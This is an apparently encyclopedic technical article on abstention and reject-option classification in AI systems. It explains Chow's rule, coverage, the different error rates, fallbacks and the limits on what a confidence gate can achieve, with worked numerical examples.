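# Which AI failure rates abstention can bound, and which need a more capable system

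## Abstention, coverage and error rates

In machine learning, a system abstains when it receives an input and openly declines to answer or act, so that the user or another process knows the case is still unresolved. Engineers have studied abstention since the 1950s under several names, including classification with a reject option, selective classification and selective prediction. A system that can abstain can make fewer mistakes without becoming any better at its task, because it attempts fewer cases. Some failure rates fall a long way when a system may abstain, but others stay the same or rise, and only a more capable system can reduce those.

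The theory of abstention began in the 1950s, when C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Such a machine could mistake one digit for another without anybody noticing, or it could reject the character and leave it to a rescan or a clerk. Chow worked out when rejection is the better choice in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), both of which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares the choice to that of a general practitioner faced with unusual symptoms, who can risk a diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money.

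AI systems can abstain in several ways. A language model may answer "I don't know" or refuse a request. A medical or lending system may hand an unclear case to a person, such as a radiologist who reviews an ambiguous tumour or an analyst who takes over a borderline loan application (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*). A self-driving car in dense fog may slow down or stop. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, may halt partway and report that it has halted. The fallback is whatever handles the withheld case, and it can be a person, a stronger model, a safe default or nothing.

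The reasons for declining also vary. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes queries that nobody could answer as posed, queries the model is likely to get wrong, and queries where an answer would conflict with human values, for instance by compromising someone's safety or privacy. The survey also counts hedged replies, such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be...", as partial abstention. When counting errors, it is cleaner to treat a hedged reply as an answer, because it gives the user content that may be false.

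### Predictor, gate and threshold

A system that can abstain has two parts. The predictor turns each input into an output, such as a label, a diagnosis or a page of text. The gate decides whether to release or withhold each output. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) writes the system as a pair (h, c), where h(x) is the predictor's output on input x and c(x) is the probability that the gate releases it. In most working systems c(x) is either 0 or 1.

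The usual gate releases an output when its confidence score reaches a set threshold. For an image classifier, the most common score is the largest class probability from the network's last layer. For a language model, the score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. Neither score is necessarily the true probability that the output is correct. Whether nine in ten outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct has to be checked.

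Coverage is the share of all requests on which the gate releases an output. A higher threshold gives lower coverage. The standard way to set a threshold for a chosen coverage is to run the predictor on a sample not used in its training, sort the confidence scores, and cut at the matching percentile (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*). For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 10th percentile, so the gate withholds the 10% of outputs with the lowest scores.

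Full accuracy is the share of requests the system would get right if it answered all of them. It depends only on the predictor, so moving the threshold does not change it.

### Three ways to count failure

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, and its confidence score sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Requests | Chance of a wrong output | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 1% | 6 | 594 |
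| Medium confidence | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |
| Low confidence | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.6% | 96 | 904 |

Full accuracy is 90.4%. With a gate in place, at least three different numbers could go by the name of "the error rate".

The accepted error rate, which most of the literature calls selective risk, is the share of released outputs that are wrong. If the gate releases the high and medium groups, 36 of the 900 released outputs are wrong, a rate of 4%.

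The wrong-output rate is the share of all requests that receive a wrong output. Dividing the same 36 errors by all 1,000 requests gives a rate of 3.6%. This rate always equals coverage times the accepted error rate.

The non-delivery rate is the share of all requests that do not end in a correct output. It equals the wrong-output rate plus the share withheld. Here 864 requests end in a correct output and 136 do not, so the rate is 13.6%. A withheld request counts toward this rate regardless of what the fallback later does with it.

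| Gate releases | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Wrong-output rate | Non-delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| High and medium | 90% | 4% | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| High only | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 40.6% |
| Nothing | 0% | undefined | 0% | 100% |

With no gate, the three rates are equal, which is probably why people use one word for all of them in everyday speech. As the gate gets stricter, the rates diverge, and the last moves in the opposite direction from the other two.

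The accepted error rate and the wrong-output rate are easy to confuse because both count the same mistakes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, illustrate the difference with a medical example. A patient who has received a diagnostic system's verdict wants to know how often released verdicts are wrong, which is the accepted error rate. Someone judging the whole system wants to know what share of all cases end in an undetected mistake, which is the wrong-output rate, or "generalized risk" in the paper. The "error rate" in Chow's 1970 paper is also a share of all cases, so it is not directly comparable with modern selective risk.

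The two can differ greatly. Suppose a gate releases only 10 of the 1,000 outputs, and 5 of those are wrong. Its wrong-output rate is 0.5%, slightly lower than that of the gate that releases the high group, but half of the outputs it releases are wrong. Interpreting a quoted error rate therefore requires knowing both the denominator and the coverage.

Whenever abstention reduces errors, it also withholds some correct answers. Balsubramani explains that a classifier abstains where its predictions are uncertain, and a fair number of those predictions would be wrong and the rest right. In the example, withholding the low group removes 60 wrong outputs and 40 right ones. Withholding the medium group as well removes another 30 wrong outputs and 270 right ones, or nine right answers for each error avoided. In the high group the ratio would be 99 to one. Chow noted the same pattern in practical character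 recognition, where rejection is most effective at first and removing the last errors requires a great deal more of it.

### The risk-coverage curve

A gate set at a single threshold gives one row of the table. Plotting the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, the standard way to show how well a predictor and its confidence score work together.

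When the system answers all 1,000 requests (100% coverage), the accepted error rate is 9.6%. As the threshold rises and coverage shrinks, the error curve falls steeply to 4% at 90% coverage, then more gradually to 1% at 60%. Below 60% it stays flat, because the score does not distinguish among the 600 high-confidence requests, and withholding some of them at random leaves the same proportion of errors among the rest. To reach coverage levels between these three points, the gate has to release a random part of a group. Real scores take many more values, and their curves are finer-grained and sometimes bumpy.

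The graph is simpler if it plots the wrong-output rate against coverage instead. The rate is zero when nothing is released, then rises by 0.01 per unit of coverage through the high group, by 0.1 through the medium group and by 0.6 through the low group. The slope at any point is the risk of the next cases to be released. Chow proved in 1970 that this holds for the best possible gate in general, and that its curve therefore never gets less steep as coverage grows.

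Researchers who compare many methods often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub and colleagues object to doing this with the accepted error rate, because a single error with a very high score then counts at almost every threshold and dominates the result. They propose the area under the wrong-output curve, which can be read as the average rate of undetected failures over all levels of coverage. In the example, it is about 1.5%. Such averages help rank methods, but a deployed system runs at one threshold, and the values at that threshold are what matter to its users.

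### Chow's rule

Chow sets the threshold by comparing the average loss from releasing an output with the loss from withholding it. Suppose a wrong output carries a loss of 1, a right output a loss of 0, and an abstention a loss of d, where d is between 0 and 1. If an output has probability p of being right, releasing it carries an average loss of 1 − p, and withholding it carries a loss of d. The gate should therefore withhold the output whenever 1 − p is greater than d, or equivalently, whenever p is below 1 − d. If the two losses are equal, either choice will do.

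No gate does better, because the total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses on individual cases, and the decision on one case doesn't affect the loss on another. A rule that always picks the option with the lower expected loss therefore minimizes the total. This assumes that p is the true probability given everything the system can observe, and that the predictor always gives its most probable answer. Franc and colleagues call a predictor that meets the second condition the Bayes classifier.

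Applied to the 1,000 requests, the rule selects a different gate as the price of abstaining changes. The entries below are total expected costs.

| Cost of abstaining, d | Release nothing | High only | High and medium | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | **5** | 8 | 36.5 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 50 | **26** | 41 | 96 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 86 | **56** | 96 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 286 | 106 | **96** |

When the penalty for abstaining is d = 0.05, the rule releases an output only if it has at least a 95% chance of being right. The high group meets that threshold at 99%, but the medium group, at 90%, does not. At d = 0.70 the threshold falls to 30%, so even outputs that are wrong more often than right can be released. When d is close to 0, the system with the lowest expected penalty is one that answers nothing.

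On a scale from 0 to 1, the cost of abstaining, d, is the actual cost of an abstention minus that of a right output, divided by the cost of a wrong output minus that of a right one. If a misread cheque costs $200 to put right, a clerk's inspection costs $10 and a correct reading costs nothing, d is 0.05. Chow's 1957 version also let different mistakes have different costs, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. With unequal costs, the gate compares the expected cost of the best available output with the cost of abstaining.

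The number of possible answers also matters. With two, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so a system never has reason to abstain if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error. A Bayes classifier choosing between two answers could not produce the low group in the example, which is wrong 60% of the time, because it would have given the other answer.

The rule bounds both the accepted error rate and the withheld share. Each released output has a risk of at most d, so the accepted error rate cannot exceed d. This ceiling is often loose. In the example, the accepted error rate is 4% at d = 0.20. Every withheld case has a risk above d, and these risks together cannot exceed the error rate of the system without a gate. The withheld share is therefore at most that error rate divided by d. At d = 0.20, this limit is 9.6% / 0.20 = 48%, while the actual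 share is 10%. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) derives the limit for problems with two classes, but the reasoning holds for any number.

Chow's 1970 paper also shows that, if the probabilities are correct, the error rate can be calculated without checking any answers, from how the share of rejected cases changes as the threshold moves. As the required confidence is lowered from certainty, 600 requests are accepted when the tolerated risk reaches 1%, adding 6 expected errors. Another 300 are accepted at 10%, adding 30, and the last 100 at 60%, adding 60. The total is 96, which matches the first table. This method was attractive when people had to find errors by inspecting documents by hand, and it still is. But it depends on the system's probabilities being correct, and if the system is overconfident, the calculated error rate will be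 too low.

### Fixing the error rate or the coverage

Often nobody can assign a value to d. Franc and colleagues note that the losses from an error and an abstention may be in different physical units, and Rabanser gives the example of weighing a missed diagnosis against the inconvenience of further tests. Setting a limit on one quantity and optimising the other avoids the need to convert between them.

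In the first version, the designer fixes the accepted error rate and maximizes coverage without exceeding it. With a target of 2%, the best gate releases all of the high group, which has a 1% error rate alone, and only part of the medium group, because releasing both groups in full gives 4%. A 2% rate allows 12 errors in the 600 high-confidence requests, which produce only 6 on average, so there is room for 6 more. Each medium request adds 0.10 expected errors and raises the allowance by 0.02, so it uses 0.08 of that room, and 75 of them fit. The gate therefore releases the whole high group and a random quarter of the medium group. Coverage is 67.5%, and on average 13.5 of the 675 released outputs are wrong.

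In the second version, the designer fixes the coverage and minimizes the error rate among accepted cases. This suits a fallback with limited capacity, such as a team of reviewers who can take 200 of every 1,000 cases. The gate must then release the other 800, made up of all 600 from the high group and 200 chosen at random from the medium group. The expected number of errors is 26, or 3.25% of the released cases.

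Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same type of solution as Chow's. The gate releases every case whose risk is below some threshold, withholds every case above it, and releases cases exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. Only the way of finding the threshold changes. Chow had proved part of this in 1957, showing that such a gate gives the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. The core of the argument is a comparison with another gate that releases just as many cases but selects different ones. That gate must withhold some cases that the threshold gate would release, and release equally many that the threshold gate would withhold. Swapping these cases cannot increase the number of errors, because each case now released is at least as likely to be right as the one it replaces. The random release at the threshold matters only when many cases share the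 same risk, as in the example. A finely graded score produces almost no ties.

In the first version, the threshold that meets the 2% target allows outputs with a 10% risk of error, because the safer cases bring the average down. This matters wherever safety is at stake, because the 75 people who receive a medium-confidence output face a 10% risk while the system's overall error rate is correctly reported as 2%. A designer who wants every output to carry at most a 2% risk must set the threshold at 2%, which in the example means abstaining on the whole medium-confidence group.

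In both constrained versions, the confidence score only has to put cases in the right order of risk, as Franc and colleagues show. Labels of 7, 5 and 2 for the three groups would work as well as the probabilities 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40, provided the designer can find the right cut-off from data. Chow's original rule also requires the designer to know which score corresponds to the probability 1 − d.

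In practice the risks are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The errors do the most damage when they change how requests are ranked. Suppose the score wrongly ranks 100 of the high-group requests below the low group. A gate set to 90% coverage then withholds those 100 and releases everything else, including the 100 low-group requests, which the system usually gets wrong. Of the 900 released outputs, 95 are wrong, an accepted error rate of 10.6%, compared with 9.6% without a gate.

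## Deciding which failure rate must be bounded

The gate with the faulty ranking raised the accepted error rate but slightly lowered the wrong-output rate, from 9.6% to 9.5%, because one of the 100 outputs it withheld was wrong. It roughly doubled the non-delivery rate, to 19.5%, because the other 99 were right. Anyone setting a limit on "the error rate" therefore has to choose one of these rates, and that choice largely determines whether abstention can help. Any gate can lower the wrong-output rate. Lowering the accepted error rate requires a confidence score that separates right outputs from wrong ones. The non-delivery rate can't fall below the error rate of the same system without a gate.

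In the proofs below, c is coverage and e is the error rate without a gate (1 minus full accuracy). In the 1,000-request example, e is 9.6%.

### Wrong outputs among all requests

The share of requests that receive a wrong output cannot exceed coverage, the share that receive any output. At 0.1% coverage, the wrong-output rate is at most 0.1%, even if every released output is wrong. This bound does not depend on the quality of the predictor or the kind of requests that arrive, so it holds for strange inputs and deliberate attacks as long as coverage stays at the level the designer set.

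How much coverage is lost in meeting a target depends on how the gate selects outputs. A gate that releases a random share c of outputs has a wrong-output rate of c × e. To reach 0.1% in the example, it must cut coverage to 0.1/9.6, or about 1%, and answer roughly 10 of the 1,000 requests. A gate that uses the score can release outputs only from the high group, where 1% are wrong, and reach the same target at 10% coverage, answering 100 requests with one error on average.

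Traub and colleagues describe two ways to prevent undetected failures: a predictor that fails less often, and a score that catches more of the remaining failures. Withholding outputs at random does neither, but it still lowers the wrong-output rate. A low wrong-output rate reported without its coverage is therefore not evidence that the predictor or the score works well.

### Errors among released outputs

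A random gate releases the same share of wrong outputs as of right ones, so the expected error rate among the outputs it releases is (c × e) / c = e. In the example, the accepted error rate is 9.6% at 90%, 50% or 1% coverage, apart from chance variation.

The same calculation works for any gate. Let R be 1 when the gate releases an output and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 when the output is wrong and 0 otherwise. The covariance of R and W, which measures how far the two go together, is the wrong-output rate minus c × e. Dividing by c and rearranging gives

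accepted error rate = e + Cov(R, W) / c.

The accepted error rate falls below e only if the covariance is negative, which means the gate releases wrong outputs less often than right ones. For the gate that releases the high and medium groups, the covariance is 3.6% − 90% × 9.6%, or −5.04 percentage points. Dividing by 0.9 gives −5.6 points, which lowers the error rate from 9.6% to 4%. The faulty ranking had a positive covariance, so its accepted error rate rose.

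Once the score can no longer separate correct outputs from wrong ones among those that remain, withholding more of them doesn't lower the accepted error rate, which is why that rate never falls below 1% in the example. The system can meet a 0.1% limit on the wrong-output rate at 10% coverage, but it cannot meet a 0.1% limit on the accepted error rate at any coverage.

### Requests that end without a correct output

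A request ends in a correct output only if the predictor's output is correct and the gate releases it. The share of requests that end this way is therefore at most full accuracy. The non-delivery rate is e plus the share of requests on which the gate withholds a correct output, so it is at least e. For the gate that releases the high and medium groups, it is 9.6% + 4% = 13.6%.

Even a perfect gate, one that withholds every wrong output and no right ones, stays at the floor.

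| Gate | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Wrong-output rate | Non-delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Random, strict | 1% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Random, lenient | 90% | 9.6% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Score, high and medium groups | 90% | 4% | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| Perfect | 90.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.6% |

The perfect gate removes every false answer, but 96 people in 1,000 still don't get a correct one. If a service must answer 95% of requests correctly, the system's accuracy when it answers every request must be at least 95%, and improving the gate cannot make up a shortfall.

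The proof assumes a fixed predictor. Some systems respond to low confidence by trying again, searching for more information or reasoning for longer. Those extra steps are then part of the predictor, and its full accuracy has to be measured with them. Training a model to abstain can also change the predictor, because the model may become better at answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of such training over a separate gate comes largely from stronger answering and much less from more accurate decisions about when to abstain. Earlier work on image classifiers found something similar. If a new version of a system has a non-delivery rate below the old version's floor, its predictor has improved.

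### Adding the fallback

A withheld request has so far counted as unresolved. In practice a fallback usually deals with it, and the fallback makes mistakes too. If a is the accepted error rate and f is the share of withheld cases that the fallback gets wrong, then

total error rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose the gate releases only the high group and sends the other 400 cases to people who err on 5% of them. The system makes 6 errors and the people make 20, so the overall error rate is 2.6%. If the people err on 20% instead, they make 80 errors and the overall rate is 8.6%.

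Both totals are below 9.6% because the system would have done worse than the fallback on the 400 withheld cases, getting 90 of them (22.5%) wrong. Adding a fallback changes the outcome only on withheld cases, so the total error rate changes by the withheld share times the difference between the two error rates on those cases. People who err on 5% of them lower the total by 40% × 17.5 points, or 7 points. People who err on 20% lower it by one point, and people who err on more than 22.5% make it higher than it was with no gate. The whole reduction comes from the fallback's greater capability on the cases it receives, and the gate contributes by sending it the cases where that advantage is large.

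The next table gives the total error rate for several fallbacks, each with the same error rate on every case.

| Gate releases | Fallback never errs | Fallback errs on 5% | Fallback errs on 20% | No fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| High and medium | 3.6% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| High only | 0.6% | 2.6% | 8.6% | 40.6% |
| Nothing | 0% | 5% | 20% | 100% |

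The total failure rate equals the wrong-output rate if the fallback never errs, and the non-delivery rate if there is no fallback. Anyone who cites only the wrong-output rate in a safety argument is in effect assuming that a fallback handles every withheld case without error, or that leaving those cases unhandled does no harm.

A stricter gate can also raise the total error rate. If people err on 20% of the cases passed to them, withholding the medium group as well as the low one raises the total from 5.6% to 8.6%, because the system errs on only 10% of the medium group. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) built a gate that passes a case on when the other decision-maker is likely to do better than the model. They proved that this method reduces to the ordinary reject option when the other decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. They give the example of a skin-cancer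 detector that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing these tumours, it is better to use the detector's verdict, even though it is uncertain.

The value of f is easy to get wrong because the withheld cases are seldom typical. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) gives an example with a model that checks statements about non-disclosure agreements. The model mislabels 237 of 2,091 test items, or 11.3%. If a perfect gate sends exactly those items to legal experts, and the experts score only 34.2% on them, joint performance is 92.6%, still more than 7 percentage points short of perfect. The arrangement does reduce expert time from 123 hours to about 14.

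Abstention can itself change how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure to treat. The gate withheld every wrong AI prediction and a few right ones, and the clinicians were told when a prediction had been withheld. On those items they chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 62% when they worked with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of needed treatments they failed to give did rise significantly, from 31% to 42%. Withholding the wrong predictions was still better than showing them, which lowered accuracy to 50%. Even so, the error rate of clinicians who have never worked with the system is a poor estimate of f.

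The mix of withheld cases also affects how accurately people classify them. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified galaxy images that a gate had withheld. Those who received a heavily one-sided set were less accurate on its more common class than those who received a balanced set. Real gates produce one-sided sets. On chest X-rays, three gates were each set to withhold about 10% of all cases. They withheld between 38% and 48% of the rarer class, which made up about 3% of the training images.

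Lower coverage can also raise f by increasing reviewers' workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load is 50. If reviewers in the 1,000-request example err on 5% of cases when they get 100 and on 20% when they get 400, tightening the gate from "high and medium" to "high only" raises the total error rate from 4.1% to 8.6%.

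A model used as the fallback does not get tired, but it may still be worse than the first model on the cases it receives. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested chains of models in which each one passed its least confident cases to the next. For some types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of cases. For one type, passing on any tested share of cases lowered accuracy.

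### Large numbers of requests

At a fixed failure rate, the number of failures grows with use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. A wrong-output rate of one in a million would then produce about 2,500 wrong outputs a day, or about 900,000 a year.

For some failures, even a single case is too many, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write it as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that request i produces the failure. If outcomes are independent, the product is the chance that no request does. With every pᵢ at one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over 1,000 requests, 63% over a million, and nearly 100% over a billion. A test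 on 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no failures. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

Limiting the number of wrong outputs severely reduces coverage. If K is the largest acceptable number of wrong outputs and a is the accepted error rate, the gate can release about K/a outputs in total, no matter how many requests come in. With the 1% risk of the example's high group, an allowance of 10 wrong outputs permits 1,000 answers. If a billion people ask, the gate can answer only one in a million, which meets the limit but in effect closes the service. Answering 900 million of those requests with the same allowance would require an accepted error rate of about one in 90 million, which only a far better predictor or score could achieve.

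An error rate calculated over all messages can hide failures that are concentrated in a small share of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. With the mid-2025 figure of some 700 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 490,000 people a week. These percentages measure how often such signs appear, not how well the model responds. But a system that mishandled all of those messages and no others would have an error rate of only 0.01% over all messages. A limit meant to protect people in crisis therefore has to apply to the error rate within their conversations.

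### Errors of unequal severity

In the rates above, a misspelt name and a fatal drug dose each count as one error. When errors differ in harm, the gate should rank cases by expected harm, which is the chance of each error times the harm it would do, summed over the possible errors. Franc and colleagues' results on the best gate cover this, because they define the risk of a case as its expected loss and allow any non-negative loss for each mistake.

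Suppose 100 of the 600 high-group requests concern drug doses, and a wrong dose does 50 times the harm of any other error.

| Requests | Number | Chance of a wrong output | Harm per error | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High group, ordinary | 500 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Medium group | 300 | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| High group, drug doses | 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.50 |
| Low group | 100 | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |

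At 60% coverage, a gate that ranks by probability releases the whole high group. It makes 6 errors on average, and the expected harm is 5 + 50 = 55. A gate that ranks by expected harm withholds the dose requests and releases 100 medium-group requests in their place. It makes 15 errors on average, but the expected harm falls to 15. Someone who compared the gates only by error count would therefore choose the one with more expected harm.

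The three results also apply to harm. Average harm per request cannot exceed coverage times the worst possible harm, so any gate can reduce it by answering fewer requests. Random withholding does not change the average harm per released output. If requests differ in how much a correct output is worth, no gate can recover the value of those the predictor gets wrong. In practice, the gate must estimate severity before releasing anything, which is difficult because a question about a dose may look like ordinary arithmetic.

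In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, where L depends on the question, and declining a question that has an answer loses C points. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. The model should therefore answer when p is at least (L − C)/(1 + L), which is Chow's rule with a separate penalty for errors on each question. The study mainly uses C = 2, which makes the threshold 50% when L = 5, 86% when L = 20, and 98.5% when L = 200.

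The benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half of them have no definite answer as posed, and a model earns the point for declining those. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 92% for Gemini. Gemini's final score was higher, at 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching on extended reasoning in another model, MiMo V2.5, raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 60% to 74%, but its score fell from 0.75 to 0.69 because it declined far fewer of the unanswerable ones. The exact scores depend on the weight given to each question. Language models assigned these weights by comparing questions in groups of four, and human annotators checked a selection. Still, the results show that a more capable predictor can do more expected harm if it answers more of the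 questions it should decline.

### Questions that no program can fully cover

In ordinary tasks, a better predictor lowers the minimum rate of non-delivery, perhaps to zero. For some sets of mathematical questions, no program can eliminate non-delivery. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a program that must reply yes, no or abstain to every question in finite time. The program can avoid all false answers by always abstaining. The paper's theorem concerns how much it can answer while still giving no false answers.

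Suppose A is a set of questions whose right answer is yes, and B is a set whose right answer is no. For each set, a procedure lists the members one by one, but nobody can tell from an unfinished list whether a given question will appear later. Some such pairs are computably inseparable, which means that no program can sort questions into two piles with all of A in one and all of B in the other. Imamura proves that no program can answer every question in such an A and B without ever giving a false answer. If one did, the questions it answered with yes would include all of A and none of B, so running it would separate the two sets, which is impossible.

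Suppose, for example, that a theory of formal arithmetic is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and is strong enough for Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. The theory proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. No program can say yes to every provable statement, say no to every refutable one, and abstain on some or all of the rest. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on infinitely many statements that the theory settles, because if it abstained on only finitely many, someone could add the missing answers and obtain the impossible program.

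The theorem depends on the requirement to abstain openly. Without it, a program that may run forever could look for a proof and a refutation side by side, and it would eventually answer every settled question correctly. On an open question it would never stop, and a user who was still waiting could not know which kind of question it was. Imamura notes that the theorem does not apply to decidable theories, such as the arithmetic of addition alone, and that it gives no estimate of how often deployed language models err.

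A fallback can sometimes resolve a case that the system must withhold. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes a program that asks an AI system whether the program itself will halt. If the system replies that it will, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops at once. An AI system that always finishes and never makes a false claim cannot reply that the program will halt, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system never errs can prove this in a few lines, but the system has to abstain. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a system can release only correct answers and still fail on a question that the user finds easy.

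### A sorting test for failure modes

Three questions are enough to match a failure mode with the rate that a limit should bound.

1. Is withholding itself a failure? If it is not, the wrong-output rate may be the right one, and a gate can push it as low as required.
2. Who handles the withheld case, and how often do they get such cases wrong? If somebody does, the total error rate applies. If nobody does and the case matters, the non-delivery rate applies, with its floor.
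3. Which denominator does the limit use? It may be all requests, released outputs or only the dangerous cases, or the limit may be a plain count.

A **harmful answer**, such as working instructions for making a toxic gas, is a failure only if the system releases it, so a refused request needs no fallback to stay within the limit. If the limit is on harmful answers as a share of all requests, it is a limit on the wrong-output rate, with "wrong" meaning harmful, and a gate can meet it at any level by answering fewer requests. A gate can also meet any limit on the share of malicious requests that succeed, because that share cannot exceed the share of them it lets through. If the limit is a fixed number of harmful answers, growth in traffic can push the system past it even if the rate stays the same. Harmless questions that go unanswered, such as those from chemistry students, should count toward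 a separate non-delivery rate.

When an AI system does design calculations, such as working out the load a beam can carry, the engineer relies on whatever it releases. The limit should therefore apply to the accepted error rate, weighted by severity if some beams hold up more than others. Abstention helps only as far as the confidence score separates right calculations from wrong ones. The engineer still has to calculate the withheld cases, which may well be the hard ones, and any mistakes on them count toward the error rate of the finished design.

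A **missed warning** and an abstention have the same effect if nobody acts on the abstention. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sensor readings indicate a real fault, and a monitor would recognize 80 of them if it ruled on every reading. With no fallback, at least 20% of faults go without a warning whichever readings the gate withholds, although those misses make up only 0.2% of readings. A designer can instead treat each abstention as an alarm, which catches every fault the gate withholds but also raises a false alarm for every harmless reading it withholds. Sending abstentions to a person replaces the 20% minimum with that person's own miss rate. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' miss rate went up when the AI abstained.

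An emergency response that arrives too late is a failure even if it is otherwise correct, so the definition of a correct output has to include the deadline. Withholding uses up time, so the fallback's failure rate, f, must include cases that the fallback handles properly but too late. Suppose the 1,000 requests are emergency calls, and a human dispatcher misses the deadline on 30% of withheld calls and makes a mistake on 5% of the rest. Then f is 33.5%. The system would have failed on 60% of the calls in the low group, so withholding only that group lowers the total failure rate from 9.6% to about 7%. Withholding the medium group too raises it to 14%.

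## Finding how low a gate can push the error rate

A gate can always meet a limit on the wrong-output rate by answering less often, but it can't lower the non-delivery rate below its floor. The accepted error rate is harder to predict because it depends on how accurate the predictor is, how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, and how fully the input determines the answer. A team that misses its target needs to find out which of these is the cause, since a new confidence score is usually much cheaper than a new model.

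### The perfect-ordering limit

Imagine a score that ranks every right output above every wrong one. If full accuracy is a, the gate can release a share a of all requests without a single error. Every output it releases after that is wrong, so at a higher coverage c the share of right outputs among those released is a/c. To keep the accepted error rate at or below a target r, a/c must be at least 1 − r, which gives

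c ≤ a / (1 − r).

In the 1,000-request example, accuracy at full coverage is 90.4%, so a 1% error target allows at most 91.3% coverage. With the actual score, the gate reaches 1% error only at 60% coverage. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define the selective classification gap as the difference in accuracy between perfect ordering and the actual gate at the same coverage. At 90% coverage, perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy and the actual gate gives 96%, so the gap is 4 percentage points.

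The limit also gives the minimum full accuracy a predictor needs to meet a target, because a must be at least c(1 − r). A service that has to answer 95% of requests with at most 1% of its answers wrong needs a full accuracy of at least 94.05%. The example system is almost four points short of that, and improving its confidence score cannot make up the difference.

When a model is rarely right, abstention leaves its error rate high even if it ranks its answers very well. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on diagnosing very rare diseases. In the largest model, a right answer had about a 90% chance of scoring above a wrong one. But the models were right so seldom that, if half of the released answers had to be correct, the small ones could answer at most 1.5% to 9.2% of the cases. When each model answered only the 10% of cases it was most confident about, between 2% and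 18% of its answers were right. A system that began with a retrieval step reached 74% to 83% at the same coverage, which reflects a better predictor as well as a better confidence score.

### Noise, avoidable mistakes and ranking error

Perfect ordering assumes that somebody could tell in advance which individual outputs will be wrong. Often nobody can. If the 300 medium-confidence requests are alike in every respect that the system can observe, and the model will get 10% of them wrong, no score can pick out those 30. The best possible gate then ranks cases by their true chance of being right, given everything in the input. For any other gate at the same coverage,

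accepted error rate = error rate of the best gate + ranking error.

At any given coverage, a gate's accepted error rate is exactly the best gate's rate plus ranking error, because ranking error is defined as the difference between the two. With the faulty ranking described earlier, which put 100 high-group requests at the bottom, the accepted error rate at 90% coverage was 10.6%. The best gate at that coverage has a 4% error rate, so the other 6.6 percentage points are ranking error, which a better score would remove without changing the model.

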